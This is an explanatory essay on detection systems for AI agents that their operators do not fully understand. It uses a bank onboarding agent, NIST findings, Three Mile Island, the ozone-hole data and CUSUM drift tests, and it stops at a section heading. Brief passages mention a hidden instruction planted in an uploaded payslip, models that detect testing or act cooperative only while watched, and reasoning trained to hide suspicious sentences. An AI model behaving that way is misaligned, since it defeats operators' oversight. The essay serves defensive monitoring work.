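# Monitoring and detection systems for AI deployments that operators do not fully understand

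## What it means to watch a system one does not understand

Hospitals, banks and public agencies run AI systems that their staff did not build and cannot explain. They rely on a detection system to find out when the AI goes wrong. A detection system includes everything between an event and the response to it: the stored records of what the AI did, the software that reads those records and raises alerts, the people who read the alerts, and the rules on who may act. The problem is older than AI. Radar crews, reactor operators and fuel depot staff also had to rely on readings to judge equipment they could not see into, and investigators have documented their failures far more fully than anyone has yet documented those of AI deployments.

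*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank that buys an agent to handle new clients. An agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) connected to tools that let it look things up and take actions. This one verifies identities, pulls credit histories and flags compliance risks. Suppose that after some months it starts to accept a certain kind of forged payslip. The staff would notice a crash or a jump in the monthly bill, and they would hear from honest clients whom the agent turned away. But a fraudster whom the agent let in has no reason to complain, and his file looks like every other file, with a document, a fluent written assessment and an approval.

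The limited survey evidence points the same way. Monte Carlo's *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026) reports a survey of 260 people. Of the engineers who build agents, 52% said they discover problems through customer complaints, and only 47% said they could easily trace a failure from end to end. Splunk surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering staff in ten countries. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026), 85% of them thought it important to see when a model invents an answer, and 58% said they could reliably catch it. Both companies sell monitoring software, so they have a commercial interest in these findings. Still, the 58% is if anything too high, since a team that misses an invented answer usually does not learn that it missed one.

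### Three kinds of not understanding

When people say that the bank's staff do not understand the agent, they may mean one of three things, each with a different remedy.

Operators may mean that nobody understands the system. A neural network, the kind of program underneath a language model, consists of a vast number of numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit the training examples. Engineers choose the procedure and the data, but they do not write the resulting rules, and they cannot tell from the weights why one payslip passed and another did not. The vendor does not know either. Operators therefore have to watch from outside, by storing the system's inputs, outputs and tool use and comparing them with its earlier behaviour. Research on the insides of models may one day do better. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues,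 2026), a survey of the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the lack of direct visibility into a model's reasoning and components as a gap. Monitoring the chain of thought, the text a model writes while reasoning before it answers, has shown early promise in the work the survey cites, but it needs more research.

In other cases, the vendor understands the system but the operator does not. Much of a commercial agent is ordinary software: the vendor's standing instructions to the model, the filters on its output, and the code that connects it to the credit bureau. The vendor's engineers can explain all of this, but the bank's engineers cannot see it. The bank can get access through a contract that requires documentation, notice before the vendor changes the model, and copies of the logs. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop saw a need for stronger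 contract terms on notice of incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Without that access, the bank can still monitor its own systems. When the vendor hosts the agent, the vendor holds the record of the agent's steps, but the customer keeps the audit logs of the systems the agent acts on, as a security firm's co-founder points out in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

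Access is useful even when the mechanism remains unexplained. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to find a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without it failed.

The third possibility is that someone in the bank understands the system but the person on duty does not. The engineer who connected the agent to the credit bureau may know that it approves on thin evidence whenever the bureau's service is slow, while the clerk who watches the queue at night does not. This is the cheapest of the three problems to fix, with written instructions, training and a telephone number to call. Saul (2026), who manages the incident response team for customers of Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to write down before any incident how a system degrades and what drift looks like (a change over time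 in a system's inputs or performance after deployment). He also wants a decision tree for containment that shows what staff can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. In the Splunk survey, 38% said their organisation had not settled who is responsible for monitoring AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* adds that 42% said their main difficulty was that a different team was responsible.

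The bank's agent is probably opaque in all three senses. Its operators can see its inputs and outputs but cannot explain the steps between them. Distinguishing the senses still saves effort, because a bank that confuses them can spend months pressing a vendor for an explanation that does not exist, or blame the opacity of neural networks for a failure that a one-page instruction sheet would have prevented. The distinction also limits what we can learn from older technologies. Somebody could explain a radar set or a tank gauge, even if its operator could not, so those cases bear most directly on access, training and staffing, and less on mechanisms that nobody can explain.

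### Developer, deployer, operator

The developer, which the EU's AI Act calls the "provider", trains the model or builds the product around it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the product in its own work. The operator is whoever runs the system day to day, and may have built no part of it. In the example, the AI company and the software vendor are both developers, the bank is the deployer, and its onboarding team is the operator. The deployer and the operator are often the same people.

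No single party has all the information that monitoring draws on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts this information into data about how customers integrate and use a model, data about use inside a particular application, and data about impacts and incidents. Roughly, the developer holds the first, the deployer holds the second, and the people the system has affected hold much of the third. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour for medicine, in which developers track drift and the stability of the system while the hospital or clinic monitors whether it is safe in clinical work.

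Legislators have built on the same idea. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that Article 72 of the AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, using what deployers report, though the Act gives little detail on how. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) finds a similar reliance on monitoring in NIST's voluntary risk framework. All of this depends on the parties sharing information, which Srikumar and Nguyen doubt they do. They write that the data on what an agent did is held by several companies that do not share it.

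### Why testing before release is not enough

Thorough testing before release is not enough, partly because an agent may do the same task differently on two occasions. Passing a test is therefore evidence about the agent's failure rate but does not guarantee that it will handle the next case correctly. If the bank runs 1,000 test applications and sees no failures, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 0.3% (the rule of thumb is three divided by the number of trials). At 2,000 applications a day, that could still mean up to about six failures daily.

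Even this modest conclusion holds only while real applications resemble the test applications, and uses change. The share of agents' tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or making financial transactions, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026, according to figures that Srikumar and Nguyen cite. A bank that tested its agent on reading documents may find a year later that the agent moves money. The components around a model change too. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that a modern AI system is usually a pipeline of several models, outside data sources and other automated systems, and that an update to any of them can change what the whole system does.

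Unlike other systems, an AI model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it does in use. Rao and colleagues cite cases in which models detected that they were being evaluated.

Monitoring does not replace testing, because it catches a failure only after a real client has encountered it. Examiners running a test also know which payslips they forged, whereas in live use the correct answer often arrives late, takes a lot of work to establish, or never arrives. Monitoring and testing work best together when operators add failures from live use to the next round of tests.

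### The stages of a detection system

A detection system starts from whatever someone has recorded about the monitored system's behaviour. For the bank's agent, that means prompts, documents, outputs, and every action it took with a tool. No later stage can recover what the record leaves out. According to August 2026 guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), summarised in Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026), a fully connected log source can still be useless if the data arrives late, lacks key details or has unreliable timestamps.

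A detector then flags some of the records. It may be a fixed rule that flags any approval without an identity check, a statistical test that flags a week in which approvals jump, or a second AI model that reads the agent's transcripts. Many detectors produce a score and raise an alert when it exceeds a threshold. A low threshold produces more alerts than reviewers can handle, but raising it causes the detector to miss more real events. An alert goes to a person or triggers an automatic response, such as freezing the account. If the event is rare, most alerts may well be false even when the detector is good.

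Someone then has to work out what the alert means, and different people can interpret the same alert differently. Help Net Security describes an agent stuck in a loop that calls an internal service thousands of times a minute. Engineers see a performance fault, while the security team sees what looks like an attack. Escalation passes the alert to someone with the authority to stop or change the system. One participant in NIST's workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Operators may lack the means to act as well as the authority. In Monte Carlo's survey, 36% of respondents could not disable or roll back a failing agent within minutes.

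The other stages depend on upkeep and budget, although neither handles individual events. Upkeep means keeping the detector running and adjusting it as the system changes. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, guidance that NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published in October 2026 includes shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or is tampered with, and a check that monitors and logging work before anyone restarts an agent. The budget limits how much the bank stores and how many reviewers it employs. It therefore also limits coverage, which is the share of the system's activity that any detector examines.

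The stages between an event and a response work in series, so a failure at any one of them prevents the response. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of five stages succeeds nine times in ten when the previous ones have: the event leaves a usable record, the detector flags it, the alert reaches a reviewer, the reviewer reads it correctly, and it then gets to someone able to act. The chance that the event draws a response is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A perfect detector would raise that only to 66%, so a buyer who knows only the detector's accuracy knows one of the five factors. A second, independent path, such as customer complaints, would raise the figure from 59% to about 80% if it brought up half of what the main path misses.

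### What NIST found

In 2025, Rao and colleagues asked practitioners how far organisations had got with building such systems, and NIST published the answer in March 2026 as AI 800-4. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 staff of federal agencies, one with 26 invited outside experts, and one with 157 participants through NIST's AI Consortium. These add up to 216, although elsewhere the report gives a total of over 250 and puts the outside experts at about 200. The team also reviewed the literature, starting from 23 papers and ending with 87, none later than June 2025. They drafted their categories partly by prompting three language models with the papers' abstracts. Workshop participants then criticised the draft, and two reviewers sorted the participants' statements into the revised categories.

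The result is six categories of monitoring. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the bank.

| Category | NIST's question | In the bank, for instance |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | How many forged payslips the agent accepts |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Outages and response times |
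| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Whether clerks can follow the reasons for an approval |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Instructions to the agent hidden in an uploaded document |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Whether each approval has the required identity check |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether a whole group of people loses access to banking |

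Rao and colleagues concede that the categories overlap; a forged payslip could count under functionality or security. Human factors took up a larger share of practitioners' comments in the workshops than of the literature, and security took up a smaller share.

The general finding is that everyone agrees that monitoring is needed, but best practices, validated methods and even common terms are still "nascent". Participants reported that it is often unclear what to measure, that they lack agreed baselines for judging deviations, and that nobody has said what to do when an anomaly turns up. They also complained about incentives, cost and a shortage of qualified staff.

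This evidence is limited because it is testimony. The organisers took notes but made no recordings, the participants already cared about monitoring, and nobody measured how well any particular method works. The literature also stops in mid-2025, before much of the recent growth in agents.

Later official work is consistent with this verdict. NIST held a workshop on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov, the workshop report warns that conventional monitoring of networks and user accounts may miss changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised actions by an agent. Because outputs vary, investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident. NIST plans to revise its incident-response guidance and examine how logging should change, but according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it has set no deadlines.

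The October 2026 guidance is more concrete, listing ten voluntary practices under five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the guidance uses "super intelligence" where others write AI because of an executive order on official wording. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little human supervision. A bank that has bought its agent from a vendor can still use some of the practices.

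## What to measure when the mechanism is unknown

The bank wants to know how many forged payslips its agent accepts, but it has no way to measure that directly. It can track approvals per day, complaints, or the share of decisions that a clerk overturns, and hope that one of these changes when forgeries get through. Each is a proxy, a quantity that people measure in place of the one that matters because it is easier to measure.

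An engineer who knew how the agent fails could choose the proxy well. If it approves on thin evidence when the credit bureau is slow, for example, the engineer would record the bureau's response time next to each approval. Without that knowledge, people tend to measure whatever the software already reports. Participants in NIST's workshops named two versions of this problem, according to Rao and colleagues. One is the streetlight effect, which means searching where data is easy to get. The other is Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. If the bank rewards its onboarding team for a low rate of overturned approvals, the clerks may simply overturn fewer of them.

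### A theorem about regulators and models

A well-known theorem in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, appears to show that nobody can control a system without a model of it. The theorem comes from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). A regulator here is anything that acts to keep outcomes steady, such as a thermostat or an airport control tower.

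In Conant and Ashby's set-up, S is the set of states the system can be in, R is the set of actions the regulator can take, and Z is the set of outcomes. A fixed rule gives the outcome for every pair of state and action. Each state has a fixed probability, and a regulator is defined by the probability that it takes each action in each state. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z). Entropy measures how widely the outcomes scatter, and it is zero when the same outcome always occurs.

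Suppose a cellar has a pump, and half the days are wet. The water level holds steady if the pump runs on wet days and stays off on dry ones, and otherwise it changes. If the pump always stays off on dry days but runs on only 90% of wet days, the level holds steady on 95% of days, and the entropy of whether it changes on a given day is about 0.29 bits. If the pump ran on every wet day, the entropy would be zero.

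The proof generalises this step. Suppose that in some state a supposedly optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. Shifting a little probability between the two actions, in whichever direction makes the overall probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal, lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator might take in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and we can keep one and drop the rest. This leaves a mapping from S to R that assigns exactly one action to each state, which Conant and Ashby call a model. They accept that other regulators may do equally well without a model, but those are more complicated than they need to be.

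The obvious objection is that such a model can contain very little. A list with two entries, "wet: run" and "dry: rest", qualifies, although it contains nothing about rain or groundwater and cannot predict tomorrow's level. If one action suits every state, even a switch jammed in the right position qualifies. Conant and Ashby were aware of this difficulty. They considered many possible definitions of "model" and conceded that one might seem able to prove almost any claim by adjusting the definition.

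The theorem has other limits that matter for monitoring. Low entropy means that outcomes are constant, not that they are good. A pump that runs only on dry days also scores zero, because the water level changes every day. The proof also lets the regulator's action depend on the system's true state, which assumes that the regulator can tell the states apart. Operators of an opaque system struggle to do this.

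A detection system, together with the people who act on its alerts, is a regulator in this sense. A reliable list of states and responses would satisfy the theorem, and the bank could arrive at one by trial and error without understanding how its agent reads payslips. The theorem does not identify which quantity to record, but designers can test a proposed record by listing pairs of states that need different responses and checking whether the record would differ within each pair. If both states in a pair leave the same record, no way of reading it can get both right.

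Understanding causes still helps an operator act before harm occurs. Conant and Ashby give the example of a cow keeping warm. A centre in the cow's brain raises heat production only after the blood has cooled, but nerves in the skin sense cold air and start the response before the blood temperature drops. A bank that waits for fraud losses is reacting late, as the brain centre does. To react earlier, it has to know what precedes a bad approval. It also has to revise that knowledge, because the best mapping changes whenever the probabilities of the states change, for instance after a vendor updates the model.

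### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island shows what happens when two states that need opposite responses leave the same record. Unit 2 of the Pennsylvania nuclear plant heated water under high pressure in its core and piped it through steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply, the feedwater, to drive a turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, filled partly with water and partly with steam, kept the pressure in the reactor's circuit steady. A relief valve on top opened when the pressure rose too high.

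Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the feedwater pumps stopped. The reactor water heated up and expanded, and the relief valve opened as intended. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Radioactive decay went on producing heat, at first about 6% of what fission had produced, so the core still needed cooling water. At 13 seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Over a third of the reactor's coolant, some 32,000 gallons, escaped in the first 100 minutes.

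A light on the control panel indicated that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the light showed only that a signal to close had been sent. The light was working correctly, but it would have looked the same whether the valve had closed or stuck open. A sensor on the valve itself would have distinguished the two.

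The temperature of the pipe that carried steam away from the valve gave the operators another clue. One emergency procedure listed 200°F as a sign of an open valve, and another told operators to close a backup valve at 130°F. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, which kept the pipe above 130°F on ordinary days and made the procedures' limits useless. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered earlier readings of 198°F and just over 200°F. He recalled about 230°F on the night of the accident, which he attributed to heat left over from the valve's brief, normal opening. The recorded temperature reached 285°F. His explanation was reasonable for a moderately hot pipe shortly after the valve had opened, but less so as the pipe stayed hot.

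The most damaging proxy was the water level in the pressuriser. The plant had no gauge for the water level around the core, and in normal operation a healthy level in the pressuriser meant that the whole circuit was full. But with the valve at the top of the pressuriser open, water rose into it while the circuit as a whole was losing water. After five and a half minutes, steam bubbles formed in the reactor and pushed more water up into the pressuriser. The gauge was probably reading correctly, but the level no longer indicated how much coolant the reactor held.

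Two large emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had learned in training never to let the system "go solid" (fill completely with water), because pressure then becomes hard to control. Seeing the water level rise, Edward Frederick, one of the two control room operators, shut down one pump and cut the other to under 100 gallons a minute. The crew should have realized from the falling pressure and steady coolant temperature that they were losing coolant, but they would have had to read the two values together and understand the combination. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and later testified that he had never seen a high water level with low pressure.

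The control room had plenty of data, with more than 100 alarms going off within minutes. At 4:11 one of them signalled water collecting at the bottom of the containment building, and at 4:20 instruments showed an unusual neutron count in the core, a sign of steam bubbles. Around 5 a.m. the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam mixed with water. Craig Faust, the other operator, later said of the alarms, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The crew also missed two other panel lights that correctly showed that valves on the emergency feedwater lines were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the crew missed the other. They found the closed valves after eight minutes, and the delay had no significant effect on the outcome.

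The crew shut the backup valve at 6:22. It is unclear whether anyone had worked out the cause by then. An engineer from the reactor's manufacturer had asked about the valve on a conference call. But Frederick testified once that a supervisor from the next shift suggested closing it, and another time that the crew could think of nothing else to try. Nobody restored the full flow of emergency water for almost another hour. By about 6:48, as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core was above the water.

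Some people understood this failure before the accident. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency water there too. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, the crew closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, and the event did no serious harm.

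In November 1977 Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, proposed that the company warn its customers against cutting off emergency water too soon. His colleague Bert Dunn repeated the recommendation in a February 1978 memo, warning that if an earlier incident had happened at full power, the core might well have been uncovered and damaged. Another department then asked whether the advice might cause operators to fill the system completely with water. That question was still unresolved when the Three Mile Island accident happened in March 1979, and the plant's operators had received no new instruction. The President's Commission found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had concentrated on large breaks in the cooling system and paid too little attention to smaller leaks like the one at Three Mile Island. The sociologist Charles Perrow later used the accident as the starting point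 for a theory of failures in complex systems.

### The readings that NASA is supposed to have thrown away

The operators at Three Mile Island misunderstood their instrument readings, whereas a satellite instrument over Antarctica produced readings outside the range that its software could interpret.

*Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) reported that spring ozone above Antarctica had fallen considerably, based on ground measurements at the British station at Halley Bay. NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone worldwide since 1978. The popular explanation for why NASA did not report the loss first is that its software discarded the low readings as errors. *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, repeats this version, in which the scientists told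 the computer to ignore values outside the expected range.

Friedrich Pukelsheim, a statistician, had often heard colleagues say that NASA's software discarded the low readings that would have revealed the Antarctic ozone hole. None of them could supply any facts, so he wrote to NASA. He published the reply in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990). It came from Richard McPeters, who headed the team that processed the data. McPeters wrote that the software discarded no readings but flagged those below 180 Dobson units (the standard measure of the ozone overhead) as possible errors, because nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983. He traced the story to a colleague who had not been involved in the processing at the time and gave a wrong answer in a television interview.

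The flag resulted from how the satellite works. Its instrument measures ultraviolet light scattered back from the atmosphere, and software infers the ozone from that light. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) reports that the software relied on 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height, which covered totals from 200 to 650 units. The software could not give a reliable answer far outside that range. The satellite's ozone figure was therefore also a proxy, and it depended on the atmosphere staying roughly as it had been before.

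Slow computers had put the processing about nine months behind, so the team didn't reach the data for October 1983 until mid-1984, when the number of flags jumped. The team first suspected the instrument, which had outlived its design life, and compared its values with those from the South Pole, the only Antarctic ground station whose readings it had. The station's readings were about 300 units where the satellite's were below 180. The station's readings were wrong because its staff had measured at the wrong wavelengths. In October 1984, new data from the South Pole agreed with the satellite. The team submitted a summary in December for a conference the following August, but Farman and colleagues published in May, before the conference took place.

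Most of this account comes from the people whose reputation was at stake. Joseph Farman disagreed with it in an interview for the British Library, which a reader quotes beneath Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017). He said that NASA was flagging about 70% of the October data while "no-one was looking at it". Bhartia and McPeters claim that the team found the problem within hours. The conference summary shows that the team had accepted the low values before the British paper appeared, but not how quickly anyone noticed the flags. The claim that software deleted the readings is false on both accounts, as Farman himself said that NASA had kept them and could go back to them.

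Kleespies (2015), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, recalls an earlier warning. In 1978 he was working for a NASA contractor on data that an earlier satellite had collected in 1970 and 1971. When he plotted where the software had failed to produce a value, the failures caused by very low ozone clustered over Antarctica. The senior scientists discussed the plot for most of an hour without resolving it. This is one man's memory after more than 35 years, and it does not establish that there was an ozone hole in 1970. But the location of the failures was informative, because random instrument faults would probably not have clustered over one continent.

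Better access to other people's measurements would have shortened the delay. In October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin, Farman's co-author, wrote to NASA's centre at Wallops Island to ask whether satellite data could confirm the low values at Halley Bay. Wallops did not manage the satellite instruments, and there is no record that his question reached the team that did. That team did not have the Halley Bay data because the British did not send it to the world archive. Schmidt concludes that poor communication between research groups explains more than excessive trust in algorithms does. For designers of detection systems, the case supports keeping the raw readings, counting the flags and plotting where they fall. It also supports having more than one outside reference, since the team's only check misled it.

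### What an AI system leaves on record

The bank can store all of its agent's inputs (uploaded documents and clerks' requests) and outputs (assessments and decisions). The inputs can reveal a change in the kind of client who applies, or an attempt at manipulation, such as an instruction hidden in white text on a payslip. They show much less about why someone asked for something. Rao and colleagues cite this as a limitation of Clio, a tool the AI company Anthropic uses to analyse how people use its models. The outputs can reveal a skipped step or a sudden rise in approvals, but a false assessment may read exactly like a true one.

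These are also the records that privacy law and contracts restrict most. According to the literature that Rao and colleagues review, companies cannot legally share logs containing personal data without consent, and promises to business customers may block sharing as well. A vendor may therefore be unable to share the log that would explain a failure at the bank. Removing names helps only partly, since a third party can still use timestamps and details of an agent's activity to identify the user. Some tools protect individuals better by reporting only summaries of many conversations, but this can hide the single file that an investigator needs.

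#### Actions taken with tools

A log of tool use lists each request the agent made to another system, including which records it looked up, what it changed, and when. This is usually better evidence than the agent's own description of its work, since an agent can write that it verified an identity without contacting the identity service. But a log kept on the agent's side has the same weakness as the light at Three Mile Island. It may show that the agent sent a command to freeze an account, but only the account system can show that the account is frozen. The bank should record both the command and the account's actual status, and raise an alert when they disagree. Even then, the log would not reveal a bad decision carried out through permitted steps, such as when an agent looks up the right records but misjudges a payslip.

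Assembling the full list is hard. Participants told Rao and colleagues that logging is difficult when the parts of a system run on separate infrastructure. According to the literature, communication delays also make it impossible to capture the state of many agents at the same instant. In the bank's case, the vendor may log the agent's request under one reference number while the credit bureau logs its reply under another, on a clock that runs two seconds slow. If two agents query the bureau at once, staff may be unable to tell which reply led to which approval. A shared identifier attached to every request would solve much of this, but agent identifiers are not yet standardised. The bureau would also have to agree to store the identifier and release its logs.

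#### Chain of thought

A model's chain of thought can reveal things that a list of its actions does not. If the agent writes that the bureau has not answered and that it will approve the client anyway, a reviewer learns the error and its cause. The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong, because the chain of thought is itself an output of the model and may not describe all the computation behind a decision. Some vendors also withhold the chain of thought from customers or supply only a summary, so the bank may need to negotiate for access.

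An AI model might appear cooperative while it is being monitored and pursue other goals when detection is unlikely, a possibility raised in the literature that Rao and colleagues review. Goodhart's law is also a concern, because a model trained to avoid suspicious sentences in its reasoning may learn to leave out the sentences and keep the behaviour. Rao and colleagues also cite a prediction that developers may have to accept slightly weaker models or higher running costs so that agents can still be monitored. This prediction suggests that the bank should not assume that records of a model's reasoning will stay as informative as they are now.

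#### Internal activations

Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes at each layer as it processes text. They could in principle reveal information that the model never writes down, for instance that it represents a document as suspicious but approves it anyway. Rao and colleagues quote a paper that reports a growing consensus that rigorous evaluation needs access to a model's internals. That paper is about testing before release, but Rao and colleagues argue that the point also applies to monitoring.

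Engineers can store every activation and still not know what to look for, because they do not know what most of the patterns mean. The volume of data is also an obstacle. A hypothetical model with 80 layers and 8,192 two-byte numbers per layer produces about 1.3 megabytes for each token (a word or part of a word). A file of 2,000 tokens would take 2.6 gigabytes, and 2,000 applications a day would take about 5 terabytes. An operator would more likely compute a few scores while the model runs and discard the rest, which means deciding in advance what matters. A bank that rents a model through a vendor usually cannot see the activations, and developers treat details of their models as trade secrets. A bank that runs an openly available model on its own machines could record the activations, but it should assume that its privacy duties extend to them because they derive from clients' documents.

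#### Complaints and later effects

Complaints can reveal failures that nobody thought to look for, so they are valuable when the mechanism is unknown. A client whom the agent turned away because of an unusual surname can report a problem that the bank has no category for. But complaints come from a biased sample. Participants told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore automatic surveys, or that only unhappy users answer them. Other users do not know that they can report a problem, or find reporting too much work. A fall in complaints may therefore mean that the agent has improved, or that the complaint form has become harder to find. Complaints also contain personal details, and the bank may have to remove some of these details before forwarding a complaint to the vendor.

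The effects on other systems come closest to what the bank cares about. Its payments system can show that a new account received stolen money, and its loan records can show that a borrower never had the salary on the payslip. This evidence may arrive months after the approval, by which time the vendor may have changed the model. It is also systematically incomplete. The bank sees how approved clients behave but not how rejected ones would have behaved, so wrongful rejections leave almost no trace in its loan records. The bank will usually need a legal basis to follow a client into another institution's records. Some harms can't be seen in any single case. Rao and colleagues cite a paper on incident reporting that raises the question of how a database could capture a harm spread across thousands of people, none of whom can observe it individually.

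Some AI use may also leave no record with the bank. Workshop participants mentioned staff who have access to approved AI tools but put some questions to services on their personal accounts. If a clerk pastes a payslip into such a service and copies the answer into the file, the bank's logs will show a human decision. Monitoring the approved agent more closely would not detect this, and inspecting employees' own devices raises privacy problems.

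For some questions, the bank can avoid proxies by checking a random sample of decisions directly. Staff could pick 50 approved applications a week and, with the clients' consent, telephone the employers named on the payslips. If 1% of approved files contained a forged payslip, one week's sample would have about a 39% chance of including at least one, and six weeks of samples would have about a 95% chance. This is slow, and it would take much longer to catch a rarer kind of fraud. But staff can do it without understanding how the agent reads a payslip, and the bank can use any forgeries they find as known failures to test its other records against.

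## How a detector turns records into alerts

Staff can telephone employers about only 50 files a week, whereas a detector has to get through all the records.

Some detectors can be built only by someone who understands how a fault occurs. An engineer who knows about the slow credit bureau can write a rule that flags every approval made without the bureau's reply. The rule will reliably catch that fault but no others. The detectors in the table below do not require this understanding, but they have other requirements.

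| Detector | Reads | Produces | Needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift test | A daily rate, or the mix of incoming cases | A measure of how far recent values have moved | A stable period that can serve as normal |
| Classifier | One message, document or answer, or the activations behind it | A score for how closely it resembles known bad cases | Labelled examples of the failure |
| Model reviewer | A whole session | A severity grade, usually with reasons | A written description of what counts as bad |
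| Clustering | Thousands or millions of conversations | Groups of similar conversations | Nothing specific, but someone must recognise a suspicious group |

### Statistical tests for drift

Suppose the bank's agent sends about 5,000 requests a day to other systems, and normally 2.0% of them fail. If the failures are independent, the daily failure rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. One night the vendor changes something, and the true rate rises to 2.3%. That is 15 extra failures a day, too few for anyone to notice on a graph.

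The simplest test checks each day separately against a limit. Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs introduced charts of this kind for factories in the 1920s. A common limit is three standard deviations from the average, which here means 2.6%. After the change, each day has only a 6.7% chance of exceeding the limit, so the bank would wait about 15 days on average for an alert. The test is slow because it doesn't use earlier days' results. Five days in a row at 2.5% would be extremely unlikely if nothing had changed, but none of them would trigger an alert.

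E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, published a rule in 1954 that keeps a running total instead. It is known as CUSUM, for cumulative sum:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ − k), with an alert when S_t > h

Here x_t is the rate on day t and μ is the normal rate. The allowance k is subtracted every day, so that ordinary fluctuations do not build up, and a common choice is half the rise one wants to catch. The total never falls below zero, which stops a run of good days from hiding a later deterioration. The bank wants to catch a rise of 0.3 points, so it sets k at 0.15 and the threshold h at 0.8. The first six days after the change might look like this:

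| Day | Failure rate (%) | Rate minus 2.15 | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2.4 | +0.25 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 2.1 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2.5 | +0.35 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 2.3 | +0.15 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 2.4 | +0.25 | 1.00 |

The alert comes on day 6, although no single day reached 2.6%. These figures are typical of a true rate of 2.3%. At that rate, the average path rises 0.15 points a day and crosses 0.8 on the sixth day.

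Lowering h makes a rule detect changes sooner but also raises more false alarms. Designers therefore look at the average run length, which documentation from the statistics company SAS defines as the expected number of samples before a signal. It should be long while nothing has changed and short once something has. By a standard approximation, the bank's CUSUM would raise a false alarm about once in 2,000 days, compared with about once in 740 days for the single-day rule. It would also detect this small, lasting rise sooner. A one-day spike to 2.8% would set off the single-day rule immediately but add only 0.65 to CUSUM's running total, so it makes sense to run both.

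After a repair, the bank wants to know quickly whether it worked. JMP, another statistics package, documents a variant for such cases that starts the total above zero, at a "head start" value. If the fault is still there, the total reaches the alert threshold sooner.

All of this assumes that the bank knows the normal rate. If the true normal rate were 2.15% and the bank had put it at 2.0%, the same CUSUM would raise a false alarm about every 27 days. A rate that rises every Monday can also cause false alarms. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops asked what happens to drift monitoring when people intervene quickly on what it finds. If clerks start correcting the agent's failed requests by hand, the recorded rate may return to 2.0% even though the agent has not improved.

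The same approach works on the mix of incoming cases. If the share of self-employed applicants jumps from 10% to 13% on a day with 2,000 applications, the change is about 4.5 times what chance would typically produce. But a bank that tests 100 such features a day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, should expect an average of one false alarm a day, and many real changes in the mix are harmless.

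### When the right answers come late or never

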